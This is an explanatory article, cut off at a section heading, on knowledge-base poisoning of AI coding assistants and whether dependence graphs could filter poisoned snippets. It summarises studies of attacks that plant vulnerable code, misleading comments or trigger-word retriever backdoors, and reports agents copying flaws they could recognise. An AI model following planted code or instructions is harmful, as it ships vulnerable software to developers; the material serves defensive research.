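# Static dependence analysis as a filter for poisoned code retrieved by AI coding assistants

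## How does code from a shared repository reach an AI coding assistant?

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or edits software with the help of a large language model. The model's training data leaves out newer code, such as what a company's engineers wrote last week. Many assistants make up for this by searching existing code for passages relevant to the task and copying them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented code generation. The collection being searched is called the knowledge base, the component that ranks its entries is the retriever, and a retrieved piece of code, usually a function or a few lines, is a snippet.

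The method is vulnerable because a model tends to imitate the code in its prompt, and an attacker may have planted that code. Poisoned code is code that an attacker places in a source so that an assistant will retrieve it and produce harmful output. Some retrievers choose snippets using graphs of how functions, files and projects depend on one another, and security analysts use similar graphs to trace dangerous flows of data through a program. Whether an assistant could also use its retrieval graph to catch poisoned code depends in part on how the code reaches the model and how much of the original program comes with it.

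### One request, from index to output

Before a developer asks an AI coding assistant for code, the system indexes the repository by splitting its files into passages that can be searched. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early system for completing code across a whole project, slid a window of fixed length over every file. For completing single lines, the window covered 20 lines and moved down 10 at a time, so each passage overlapped the next by half. Commercial products often also convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Atlassian's *What is code context?* describes a system that keeps such an index and re-indexes changed files after every push. According to GitHub, the first indexing of a large repository takes up to 60 seconds, and later changes typically appear in the index within seconds of the developer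 starting a new conversation. An assistant can therefore retrieve a harmful change almost as soon as it enters the repository.

To retrieve code, Zhang and colleagues used the last lines of the unfinished function as the query. Their basic retriever treated the query and each snippet as sets of tokens (roughly, words and symbols) and scored their similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens the two share divided by the number that occur in either. If the query from the export function and a snippet share 6 tokens and contain 12 different ones between them, the score is 0.5. An embedding retriever compares the lists of numbers instead, and can match a request about "orders" to a function about "purchases". *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey by Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), explains that a graph retriever first finds a few matching functions or files and then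 follows links from them, for instance to the functions they call. All of these methods select code for its relevance, without checking whether it is safe.

Many systems then re-rank. The retriever returns a generous set of candidates, and a second model scores the request together with each candidate and keeps a smaller number. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write out the steps as equations, which combine into two lines:

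*E* = Rerank(*q*, Retrieve(*q*, *C*, *K*), *k*)

*y* = LLM(*q*, *E*)

Here *q* is the request, *C* the knowledge base, *K* the number of initial candidates, *k* the number kept, *E* the snippets kept and *y* the generated code. The security problem is that *y* depends on *E*, which comes from *C*, and strangers may have contributed to *C*.

To assemble the prompt, Zhang and colleagues put up to ten snippets before the unfinished code, in ascending order of similarity, so that the closest match is nearest to the point where the model continues. They put each snippet's file path above it, which shows where the code came from but not who wrote it or whether anyone reviewed it. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) intercepted the network traffic of leading assistants to see their prompts and found flat strings of text with no mark of authorship. All seven major assistants they surveyed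 gathered context automatically, and none let the developer view, limit or log what it had gathered. That finding is partly out of date, since Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* now lists settings that keep chosen files out of the search. These settings select files by name and folder, so they help more against clutter than against an untrustworthy contributor.

Finally, the model generates the code. RepoCoder can then use this first draft as a new query, because a rough draft of the export function should resemble the code it needs more closely than the half-written original did. Assistants that work as agents search more extensively. In Visual Studio Code's example, an agent asked to add error handling to a payment service searches by meaning, searches for exact text, traces where the payment functions are used, opens files, and searches again if something is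 missing. Every match from a text search enters the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. A snippet can therefore reach the model without passing through a re-ranker, and a check placed only after the re-ranker would miss it.

### The project itself, or a collection built from public code

Work on poisoned retrieval covers two easily confused situations. In the first, the knowledge base is the project that the developer is editing, which Tao and colleagues describe as the typical arrangement. Co-workers, contractors or volunteers may have written parts of it. Štorek and colleagues study this setting, and their attacker is a malicious contributor with commit privileges (permission to add changes to the shared code). Once a change enters the main version, the version-control system carries it to every other developer, and their assistants retrieve it from there. Štorek and colleagues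 also assume that the attacker knows which parts of the project the assistant is likely to gather and has a local copy of the victim's set-up to experiment on. They defend these demanding assumptions by pointing to recent attacks on software supply chains, concern about insiders, and organisations' tendency to standardise on a few assistants.

In the other setting, the knowledge base is an external collection built from public repositories, datasets and documentation, so the attacker doesn't need to be part of the victim's project. Gadey and colleagues assume only that the attacker can publish code in a public source that a curator may later collect. This attacker cannot see the knowledge base, the retriever, the model or the prompt, and cannot send the system test requests. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and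 colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker in this setting. The first can observe or predict what developers will ask for, perhaps from public requirements or code-review discussions. The second cannot, and has to spread vulnerable examples over common programming tasks in the hope that some request will match.

An outside attacker succeeds only if the curator collects the poisoned source, the retriever ranks the snippet highly for some later request, and the model follows it. In the experiments, both teams put the poisoned code into the knowledge base themselves, so their attack success rates don't measure how often a real curator would take in a stranger's file.

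Products combine these settings. Visual Studio Code, for example, gives its agents separate tools for searching the open project and GitHub repositories elsewhere, so a single request can draw on both. The difference still matters for analysis, because an analysis of a snippet from the open project can use the rest of the project, including the code that calls the snippet and the code it calls, while a function from an external collection may arrive alone.

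The attacker changes the model's context without changing the parameters (the numbers set during training) of either the model or the retriever. The model still continues code in keeping with its context, as its developers intended.

### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

Two better-known attacks resemble this one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can plant bad examples that alter the model's parameters, and the effect lasts until further training removes it or the model is retired. An attacker who controls a resource the system consults at run time does not change the parameters. Once a poisoned snippet is deleted from the index, the next request cannot retrieve it, although any code the assistant has already written from it remains. The same public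 file could in principle do damage by both routes, since model developers also gather training data from the web. GitHub says, however, that Copilot does not use indexed repositories for training.

Prompt injection relies on instructions, typically a sentence on a web page that tells the model to disregard the user and do something else. NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection because in both cases the attacker works through a resource instead of interacting with the model directly. Štorek and colleagues separate the two, and their distinction is more useful for filtering code. Poisoned code can be an example for the model to copy and contain no instructions, so a filter that searches for commands addressed to the model would find nothing. The distinction blurs a little because the model also processes code comments, which can contain instructions.

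### Vulnerable, backdoored and malicious code

"Poisoned" describes how and why a piece of code got into a source, but not what the code does. The usual terms for what it does are imprecise enough to cause problems.

Vulnerable code has a weakness, intended or not, that an attacker can exploit. Lin and colleagues give the example of `gets`, an old C function that reads a line of input without checking that the line fits in the memory set aside for it. A programmer who uses it may simply have learned C from an old textbook.

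Backdoored code has a deliberately hidden way past its normal security. *CWE-510*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, describes a backdoor as hidden code that responds to a special input and lets its user in without the normal checks. For example, the software of a door lock has a backdoor if it opens the lock for the owner's number and also for another number known only to the programmer.

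Malicious code is the broadest of the three terms, and MITRE counts backdoors as one kind of it. MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* gives a short definition, code that "appears to be malicious in nature", which is not much help. The longer text, which CVE Find's *CWE-506 Detail* (2006) reproduces, describes a program that performs a useful service but exploits its user's rights in a way the user does not intend. A tool that shrinks photographs and also sends the user's address book to a stranger would qualify. It need not contain a vulnerability, since it does what its author wanted.

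Some poisoned code is itself harmless. The attacker whom Štorek and colleagues study edits shared code without changing its behaviour, and the harm appears only in the assistant's output.

An analyst often cannot tell from the code whether someone meant harm. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as an intentional construct, which makes some flaws hard to classify. In a buffer overflow, which `gets` makes possible, input spills past the memory reserved for it. The flaw is a backdoor if the programmer put it there on purpose and an ordinary vulnerability if not, but the program text can be the same in both cases. Thomas and Francillon call the disputed cases deniable backdoors and conclude that nobody can distinguish them from accidents on technical grounds alone. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the version history, which records who made a change and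 when. They concede that even this evidence leaves room for human judgement.

They do regard a password written into the program to bypass the login as one clear case. This must be right in the sense that nobody adds such a password by accident, but the motive may still be innocent. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, a copy of another entry in MITRE's catalogue, mentions hidden games and outright malicious code, but also fixed accounts that developers build in to save on maintenance and support.

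This is less of a problem for a filter, because the developer at the online shop does not want a buffer overflow in the export function, regardless of who wrote the original code or why. The photograph tool is harder to judge. A backup program is supposed to send a user's files over the network, so whether that behaviour is unwanted depends on the task. MITRE suspects that the categories for ordinary weaknesses can often describe malicious code too, but adds that nobody has studied this closely.

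### Dependence in a four-line program

The graphs that might help rest on a few simple relations. This program prints the price of an order if the price is above 100:

```
1  price = read_price()
2  shop  = read_shop_name()
3  if price > 100:
4      print(price)
```

Lines 3 and 4 both use a value that line 1 defined, so each has a data dependence on line 1. Line 3 also determines whether line 4 runs, which makes line 4 control-dependent on line 3. A program dependence graph shows the four statements as points and these relations as arrows, from 1 to 3, from 1 to 4, and from 3 to 4. Line 2 has no arrows because no later line uses the name of the shop.

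A slice is the part of a program that dependences connect to a chosen statement. An analyst can find everything that can affect line 4 by starting there and following the arrows backwards. The resulting slice contains lines 1, 3 and 4, but not line 2. Slicing saves little effort with four lines, but it may reduce a file of two thousand lines to a few dozen that the analyst has to examine. The analyst can also follow the arrows forwards from a statement to find everything it can influence.

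A call graph is coarser because it records which functions call which others and ignores individual statements. Here the main program calls `read_price`, `read_shop_name` and `print`. If `read_price` fetches the number from a web page, the call graph also has an arrow from `read_price` to the function that does the fetching. An analyst who had only the four lines could not tell whether the price came from the company's own database or from anyone on the internet.

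A filter in front of the prompt would face that difficulty with every snippet. It would have to determine whether data that an outsider can influence reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without an adequate check, which is the question that taint analysis addresses. It would also have to determine whether the snippet does anything the developer's task doesn't call for. Often it would first have to determine whether enough of the surrounding program is available to answer either question, and what to do with the snippet if not. Passing every doubtful snippet would defeat the purpose of the filter, but withholding them all would deprive the assistant of examples it needed to write the function.

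## How often does poisoned code that is retrieved end up in the assistant's output?

A poisoned snippet does harm only if the retriever selects it and the model then repeats its flaw. Several teams have measured both steps, and in their headline results, between about 40% and 93% of outputs contained flaws. The range is wide partly because some teams counted every request and others counted only the requests their attacker had prepared for. The figures also include flaws that the models produce without any poison, which a filter on retrieved code cannot prevent.

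### Real vulnerable functions as poison

Lin and colleagues used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from open-source projects, each in a version with a known security flaw and a version with the flaw fixed. The fixed versions made up the knowledge base. Each request described one of the functions, and the model received a single retrieved snippet as an example. The team ran everything twice, once with JINA, an embedding retriever, and once with BM25, which ranks snippets by the words they share with the request.

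The table gives the percentage of outputs that were vulnerable. In the "one match" columns, the attacker knew the request and added one vulnerable function chosen to resemble it. In the "20%" columns, the attacker didn't know the requests and added about 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to a fifth of the knowledge base.

| Model | JINA, clean | JINA, one match | JINA, 20% | BM25, clean | BM25, one match | BM25, 20% |
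|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 32 | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| Code Llama 13B | 29 | 48 | 36 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25 | 44 | 32 | 28 | 33 | 31 |

The study's headline figure, 48%, is the worst result in the table. It is the share of requests for which Code Llama produced vulnerable code after the attacker added a separate poisoned function to the knowledge base for each request. With a clean knowledge base, the share was 29%, so the attack added 19 percentage points.

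Most of the difference between the retrievers comes from how often they selected the poison. With one matching poisoned function in the knowledge base, JINA passed a vulnerable snippet to the model for 38% of requests and BM25 for only 5%. JINA is also much better in ordinary use, ranking the correct function first for 79% of requests, against 14% for BM25. A team that improves its retriever may therefore also expose itself to more well-matched poison. Using nine poisoned functions per request instead of one raised Code Llama's figure only from 48% to 53%.

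Poisoning the output is harder for an attacker who cannot guess the requests. Adding about 2,400 vulnerable functions raised Code Llama's vulnerability rate by only 7 percentage points with the JINA retriever, and a curator might well notice that many additions.

Some flaws carried over into the output more often than others. When the attacker knew the requests and the attacker's vulnerable code was retrieved, the four models together produced vulnerable output in 79% of cases involving cross-site request forgery, in which one website tricks a visitor's browser into sending commands to another. The figure was 62% for SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command, and 36% for uploads of dangerous files. Throughout, the generated code resembled the correct solution about as closely as it had before the poisoning, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect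 it.

### Snippets written for one task

Gadey and colleagues started from a clean collection that also had 12,053 fixed functions, and added 85 poisoned ones, or 0.7% of the total. They wrote each poisoned function for one programming task that the attacker expected someone to request, and gave it one of ten types of weakness. Every poisoned function was among the three snippets that the system passed to the model for its task. The output contained the intended weakness in 68 of 85 cases (an attack success rate of 80%) with Qwen 3.5 9B, 79 (93%) with Code Llama 13B and 68 (80%) with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B.

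Code Llama's 93% is almost twice the 48% that Lin and colleagues found for the same model. Much of the gap comes from retrieval, because the poison reached the model every time in Gadey and colleagues' test. For the nine types of weakness that both teams tested, Lin and colleagues' rates for Code Llama were 53% to 73% among requests that retrieved vulnerable code. Gadey and colleagues' rates were 90% to 100% for eight of these types. For the ninth, unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from untrusted data), their rate was 50%, compared with Lin and colleagues' 64%. Gadey and colleagues' poison fitted the task more closely, which may explain their higher rates for the other eight, though the two teams also judged the outputs differently.

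The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask for. Gadey and colleagues tested 50 requests from a separate security benchmark that they had not prepared for. Poisoned code reached the prompt for 8 of them, and the model produced vulnerable code for 6 of those 8. The model was about as easy to mislead as before, but the retriever seldom returned poisoned code.

The poisoned functions also carried comments that falsely described the code as safe. Removing those comments only reduced the number of cases in which Code Llama produced the weakness from 79 to 77, so nearly all of the effect came from the code itself. Qwen's outputs resembled the poisoned functions far more closely than the safe originals, with code similarity scores of 0.59 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

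Comments alone can lead a model to write vulnerable code if they contain insecure instructions. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, placed such instructions in code comments and tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77% and 92% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 2% to 5% on a separate set of ordinary tasks. They put the comments straight into the prompt, so their rates leave out the retrieval step. Because the two sets of tasks differed, the comparison is also less exact than Gadey and colleagues' comparison of poisoned functions with safe counterparts.

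### The flaws that a filter would leave

Gadey and colleagues repeated the 85 requests on Code Llama after replacing every poisoned function with its safe counterpart. The output still contained the target weakness in 25 cases. A filter that recognised all 85 poisoned functions and substituted the safe versions would therefore cut the number of vulnerable outputs from 79 to about 25. Preventing the rest would require a better model or a check on the output.

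How much a filter can help also depends on the weakness. For improper input validation in C, the number of vulnerable outputs fell from 10 of 10 with poisoned code to none with safe code, so a perfect filter would prevent all of them. For cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has inserted, the number fell only from 10 to 6. Two equally good filters could therefore get very different scores on test sets with different mixes of weaknesses. A fair test would compare the filtered system with one that retrieves only safe code, because filtering the input cannot eliminate every vulnerable output.

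Even 25 is a rough guide, because Gadey and colleagues measured it on one model and counted only the weakness each attack targeted. They also supplied a good replacement, whereas a real filter may withhold a snippet and leave the model with the next-best match or nothing.

Gadey and colleagues built each poisoned function around a path from a source to a sink with no effective sanitiser on the way. In one Java example, a function opens a file whose name comes from a web request, and the poisoned version leaves out the safe original's check on that name. Taint analysis looks for exactly this pattern, so a filter based on it should in principle work very well on this poison. The defences the researchers tried were adding security advice to the prompt and rewording the requests. They did not run a static analyser (a tool that examines code without executing it) on the 85 functions, so it is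 unknown how many a taint analyser would have flagged.

Gadey and colleagues also instructed the AI model that judged the outputs to look for a complete path from source to sink and to answer "safe" if any link was missing. Output that was dangerous in some other way would have counted as a failed attack, so the results don't measure how much poisoned code lacks such a path.

Lin and colleagues considered using static analysis to judge the models' output but decided against it, because the models had written standalone functions that were hard to compile without the surrounding program. A filter would have the same problem with the snippets added to the prompt, at least when they come from an external collection.

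### A retriever supplied by the attacker

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with considerably more access. The victim installs a retriever that the attacker has altered and published on a model-sharing site. The attacker also adds ten vulnerable snippets to the knowledge base, less than 0.05% of its contents. The altered retriever works normally unless a request contains a certain common word, in which case it favours the planted snippets. Li and colleagues tried three such words, each appearing in 6% to 8% of the requests.

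At least one planted snippet reached the top five for 37% to 51% of the targeted requests, depending on the word and on whether the attacker could see the knowledge base. The models received the top ten snippets. Vulnerable code made up 29% to 41% of GPT-4o's outputs, compared with 18% without an attack, and 24% to 42% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 8% without an attack.

Those last two figures probably make the attack look stronger than it was. Li and colleagues also tested BadCode, an older attack on retrievers, which got a poisoned snippet into the top ten for at most about 4% of the targeted requests. Yet 18% to 23% of DeepSeek-R1's outputs were vulnerable under BadCode, compared with 8% without an attack. Poisoned snippets can't explain most of that increase, because they were hardly ever in the prompt. With BadCode as the baseline, the new attack still raised the vulnerable share,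 but by 4 to 21 points across the two models, a much less consistent effect than the headline result.

This attack changes which snippets the retriever selects, but the snippets still contain real vulnerable functions. A dependence filter placed after the retriever could therefore inspect them as usual, provided it did not rely on the retriever's scores.

### Judges that disagree

All three poisoning studies used a language model to judge whether an output was vulnerable, and the choice of judge can change the result substantially. Gadey and colleagues gave the same 85 outputs from Qwen to two judges. GLM-5.1 found the target weakness in 68, and the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found it in all 85. The team used GLM-5.1 for its main results because it was the more cautious judge, which seems sensible, but reported no comparison with human reviewers.

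Li and colleagues did make that comparison, on 100 outputs. Their AI judge had a recall of 71.2%, meaning that it flagged that share of the outputs that two reviewers considered vulnerable. Its specificity was 77.1%, so it wrongly flagged the other 22.9% of the safe outputs. If *p* is the true share of vulnerable outputs, a judge with these error rates will on average report

*r* = 0.712*p* + 0.229(1 − *p*)

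*r* is 23% when none of the outputs are vulnerable and 47% when half are. A true increase of 50 points would therefore appear as only 24, so an imperfect judge can report nonexistent flaws in the clean run and also understate the effect of poisoning. The formula may not reliably correct the published results, because the error rates probably differ from one set of outputs to another. The same method reported only 8% for DeepSeek-R1 without an attack, well below the formula's minimum of 23%.

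Lin and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 72% to 84% of outputs, depending on the language. The judge checked each output for the known flaw in the vulnerable version of the requested function. If the retriever had supplied a vulnerable snippet, the judge also checked for that snippet's flaw. It therefore checked for more flaws in the poisoned runs, which may account for some of the increase.

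Another part looks like noise. With BM25 and 20% poisoning, Code Llama's rate rose by 8 points, although only 6% of the prompts contained a vulnerable snippet. The other prompts should have been the same as in the clean run, so some of the extra vulnerable outputs must come from variation in the model's answers or in the judge's verdicts. This doesn't cast doubt on the 19-point rise with JINA, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

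The choice of models also weakens this evidence. Code Llama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Qwen 3.5 is from 2026, but Gadey and colleagues used a small version and switched off its reasoning mode. The experiments also asked for isolated functions, so the models had no project to explore, no code to compile and no tests to run. A capable assistant with all of these might notice a missing check.

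### Coding agents in 2026

Current assistants copy flaws too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in the tools developers use them with: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

Sun and colleagues based the more realistic of their two experiments on 20 tasks in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, they removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. They then built the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw. A crash meant the agent had reproduced the flaw, so they did not need an AI judge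 for this experiment.

All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower, with an average of 35. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average, so lack of knowledge does not explain why they wrote it. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they referred to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 77% of the time. The agents seldom warned of a flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three models in none.

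The second experiment had a much smaller effect. Three of the agents wrote 96 small web applications in a repository that already held other applications not needed for the task. Compared with having no other applications there, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Replacing insecure applications with secure ones therefore raised the share by 7.8 points, more than twice the gain from removing them. A filter that only withholds code would get the smaller gain. The C and C++ experiment had no version without related code, so its 35-point difference also measures the effect of replacement, and removal alone would probably achieve less.

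The effect was small and inconsistent when the weaknesses in the neighbouring applications could not occur in the new one. An attacker would therefore need poisoned code that suits the task, like the code Gadey and colleagues used.

Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate poisoning, although they note that it would exploit the same mechanism. Their results apply to the project being edited and don't measure how often an agent would pick up a stranger's snippet from an external collection. They also chose tasks that had similar code elsewhere in the project, so 35 points is not an average for all programming tasks. They ran only one known exploit per C or C++ task, so a solution that passed could still have other flaws.

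Existing code can also reach the output of commercial editors through next-edit suggestions, which the editor proposes while the developer is working and the developer accepts with a single key press. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of GitHub Copilot and the Zed editor and found that the prompt can include recently viewed files and recent edits, even ones the developer has undone. In tests that also covered Cursor, more than 70% of suggestions contained exploitable patterns in certain scenarios. The team designed those scenarios to bring out particular risks, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in everyday work. A filter that checked only search results would miss code that came from the editing history.

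Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about how they handle these suggestions. Only 12% explicitly checked the suggested code for security, and 32% said they skimmed it or rarely looked closely.

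## What dependence graphs do retrieval systems build, and what do they record?

Developers seldom check suggested code for security, so an automatic check on retrieved code could be valuable. The check would take less work to add if the retriever had already built a graph of the project that recorded the right relations. Most research systems record which files contain which functions and which functions call which others. Far fewer record data flow, meaning how values move from one statement to another, or control flow, meaning the orders in which a program's statements can run. Tao and colleagues' survey compares 33 graph-based systems, of which about six record data flow and four record control flow.

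### From folders down to variables

*GRACE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its retriever on the most varied of these graphs, the only one that the survey lists as having all six relation types. GRACE completes one missing line of code at a time. It combines eight graphs on three levels, one of which is the module, roughly a source file.

| Level | Graph | What it records |
|---|---|---|
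| Repository | Folder structure | Which folders contain which files |
| Repository | Cross-file dependency | Which files import or refer to others |
| Module | Function calls | Which functions call which others |
| Module | Type dependency | Where code uses a type and where its definition is |
| Module | Class inheritance | Which classes extend, implement or contain others |
| Function | Syntax tree | The grammatical structure of the code |
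| Function | Control flow | The possible orders of execution |
| Function | Data flow | Where each variable gets its value and where the code uses it |

GRACE adds edges between the levels of its graph. They link each file to the functions it declares, and each function to the top of its syntax tree. Inside the function, they link syntax to control flow and control flow to data flow, which shows how a branch or loop restricts the movement of values. A program could therefore follow these edges from the file that holds an online shop's export function to the statement that uses a customer's name.

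Each node also stores its code, file path and line number. Edges can store how often a call occurs, which parameters it passes and which conditions apply. The published list of attributes does not include who wrote the code or when.

The graph affects retrieval through a second similarity score. GRACE compares the unfinished code with each candidate twice, once as text and once as a graph, and combines the results:

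score = *α* × text similarity + (1 − *α*) × structural similarity

A small trained component sets *α*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each request. If *α* is 0.6, text similarity has a weight of 0.6 and structural similarity has a weight of 0.4. A candidate with a text similarity of 0.7 and a structural similarity of 0.3 then scores 0.54, while one with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.66. The second candidate ranks higher although its text is less similar. GRACE then lowers the scores of candidates that closely resemble ones it has already chosen, so that the model doesn't receive near-duplicate examples.

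GRACE's structural score depends on the code's wording too, because GRACE computes it by taking an embedding of each node's code and adding numbers that describe the node's position in the graph. A function whose pattern of calls is similar to that of the unfinished code can rank highly even if the two have no connection.

After ranking, GRACE merges the retrieved graphs with the graph of the unfinished code. It adds an edge between two nodes if a neural network scores them as similar enough and their types are compatible. These new edges are guesses about relevance, but the merged graph also contains edges that come from analysing the program. GRACE writes the merged graph as short text statements and puts them in the prompt with the retrieved code.

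Wang and colleagues report that, with the model DeepSeek-V3, GRACE reproduced the missing line exactly in 8.19 percentage points more cases than RepoFuse, an earlier graph-based system. That figure is the average of four gains, ranging from 0.82 to 18.41 points, on Python and Java tasks from two benchmarks, CrossCodeEval and RepoEval-Updated. The largest gain looks like an error. On those tasks, the paper reports that GRACE got the whole line right in 57.26% of cases but the names of its variables and functions right in only 52.70%, which is impossible because a line that matches completely also has matching names. The other three gains average 4.8 points.

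When GRACE used syntax trees as its only graph, exact matches fell by 2.0 to 3.2 points, so calls, types, control flow and data flow together added little for this task. A team that cares only about completing lines has a fairly weak reason to build graphs of them.

### GraphCoder's graph of statements

Two systems from 2024 established much of this approach. One is *GraphCoder* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which works at the finest level and ignores files, classes and calls between functions. It represents code as

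*G* = (*X*, *E*, *T*, *λ*)

*X* is the set of statements, including conditions such as the test in an `if`. *T* contains three types of edge: control flow (CF), data dependence (DD) and control dependence (CD). *E* is the set of edges, where each triple (*x*, *t*, *y*) is an edge of type *t* from statement *x* to statement *y*. The function *λ* gives the type of each edge. For a data dependence from *x* to *y*, the program must be able to reach *y* from *x* without redefining the variable that *x* sets and *y* uses.

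In this graph, the four-line program that prints a price above 100 keeps its three dependences and gains three control-flow edges, from line 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Lines 3 and 4 now have two edges between them, which is why the definition needs edge types.

GraphCoder then cuts out a slice around each statement, with a limit on its size:

1. Start at the chosen statement.
2. Add every statement on which it directly depends, for data or control.
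3. Step back along control flow to the statement that runs just before, and do the same there.
4. Stop after five steps back, or once the slice has 20 statements.

This differs from the ordinary slice, which follows dependences as far as they go and includes nothing else. If GraphCoder starts at line 4 and takes one step back, it gets lines 1, 3 and 4, the same as the ordinary slice. With a second step it also picks up line 2, which has no effect on line 4. In a long function, the step limit can also leave out a distant statement that does affect the starting line. Neither is a serious fault in a retriever, which only needs a good description of the surrounding code.

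GraphCoder stores one slice for every statement in the repository. When a developer needs the next line, it adds an empty placeholder for that line and takes a slice there too. The first stage of ranking compares this slice with the stored ones as plain text, using the same Jaccard index as RepoCoder, and keeps the best matches. The second stage compares the graphs. It pairs up their statements and adds up the cost of the differences:

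distance = Σ *γ*<sup>*h*</sup> × *c*

The sum covers the statements and edges of the unfinished code's slice. The penalty *c* is 1 for a statement or edge with no partner. It is 1 minus the text similarity for a pair of statements, and for a pair of edges it is 0 if their types agree and 1 if not. Here *h* is the number of steps from the missing line and *γ* is 0.1, so a mismatch two steps away counts a tenth as much as a mismatch one step away. Finding the best pairing would take too long, so GraphCoder uses a fast approximation.

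For each match, GraphCoder retrieves about 20 consecutive lines around the matching statement and arranges these snippets in the prompt as RepoCoder does. It uses the slice only to find the snippet, so the model receives none of the graph structure, and the snippet omits any statement in the slice that lies outside those lines. Anyone who wanted to analyse the snippet would have to go back to the stored graph.

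Liu, Yu and colleagues tested GraphCoder on RepoEval-Updated, their collection of 8,000 completion tasks from 20 Python and Java repositories. The share of missing lines it reproduced exactly was, on average, 6.06 percentage points higher than for the text-only retrieval methods they compared it with. With GPT-3.5, removing data dependences lowered that share by 3 to 5.5 points, and removing control dependences lowered it by about the same amount. Removing control flow lowered it by 5.5 to 19.5 points, partly because the slicing method can't step backwards without it.

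In later tests by Wang and colleagues, GraphCoder with DeepSeek-V3 did worse than plain text retrieval on three of four sets of tasks, including the Python tasks from GraphCoder's own benchmark. The input limit of 2,048 tokens may have hurt it, but GraphCoder's earlier gain still can't be relied on with other models and set-ups.

GraphCoder failed some tasks that every other retrieval method solved. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain that when a snippet's context closely resembles the unfinished code, the model tends to copy the snippet's next statement without adapting it. Better structural matching can therefore make copying more likely, even when the copied statement is unsafe.

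### DraCo and the origin of a variable's type

*Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (Cheng, Wu and Hu, 2024) presents DraCo, the other system from 2024, which is designed for Python. DraCo looks for the definitions that the unfinished code relies on, whereas GraphCoder looks for similar code. For example, to complete a line that begins with `order.`, a model needs information about the type of `order` and what objects of that type can do.

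DraCo records five relations that help to determine a variable's type:

| Relation | Example in Python | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns | `order = load_order()` | A variable and the expression that gives it a value |
| As | `with open(path) as file` | A name and the object that a `with` or `except` statement gives it |
| Refers | `order.total` | A mention of a variable or attribute and the existing one |
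| Typeof | `order: Order` | A variable or function and the type its programmer declared |
| Inherits | `class PaidOrder(Order)` | A class and the class whose members it receives |

Cheng and colleagues call this an extended form of data-flow analysis, but it covers less than the name implies. In their example, `v = f(p)`, the type of `v` depends mostly on what `f` returns and much less on the argument `p`, so they concentrate on the call. None of the five relations describes a flow from an argument to a result, which is the flow to trace if `p` comes from an untrusted source.

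Before any request arrives, DraCo parses the repository into modules, classes, functions and variables, and links each to the definitions it depends on. DraCo's example of retrieval comes from a real project that handles medical-style signal recordings. A function receives a variable called `signal`, calls `signal.getSignalByName(...)`, and stores the result as `newSignal`. The developer has just typed `newSignal.` and wants the expression completed.

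DraCo first finds that the programmer declared `signal` as a `RecordSignal`, a class the file imports from elsewhere in the project. It uses the folder structure to find the imported file, and matches names to find `getSignalByName` inside it. That function returns a `Signal`, so DraCo follows the link to the `Signal` class in a third file, where it finds the method the programmer needed, `setSignalTypeFromTypeStr`. Without this information, a 7-billion-parameter model had generated an attribute that the class doesn't have.

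DraCo turns the definitions it has found back into ordinary source code for the prompt. It groups them by file, puts each file's path above them, and tries to place a definition before the code that uses it. It can include whole function bodies or only their opening lines. Whole bodies gave better completions, and an analyser could also inspect them. With only the opening lines, a planted flaw inside a function would reach neither the analyser nor the model.

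Across several models and two benchmarks, completions matched the missing code exactly an average of 3.43 percentage points more often with DraCo than with RepoCoder. On one of the benchmarks, CrossCodeEval, the model StarCoder was right 34.7% of the time with DraCo, 28.8% with a version that followed imports but did no data-flow analysis, and 8.7% with no retrieval. Of the 26 points gained over no retrieval, about 20 therefore came from supplying code from other files and about 6 from choosing it by data flow.

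### RepoScope's predicted calls

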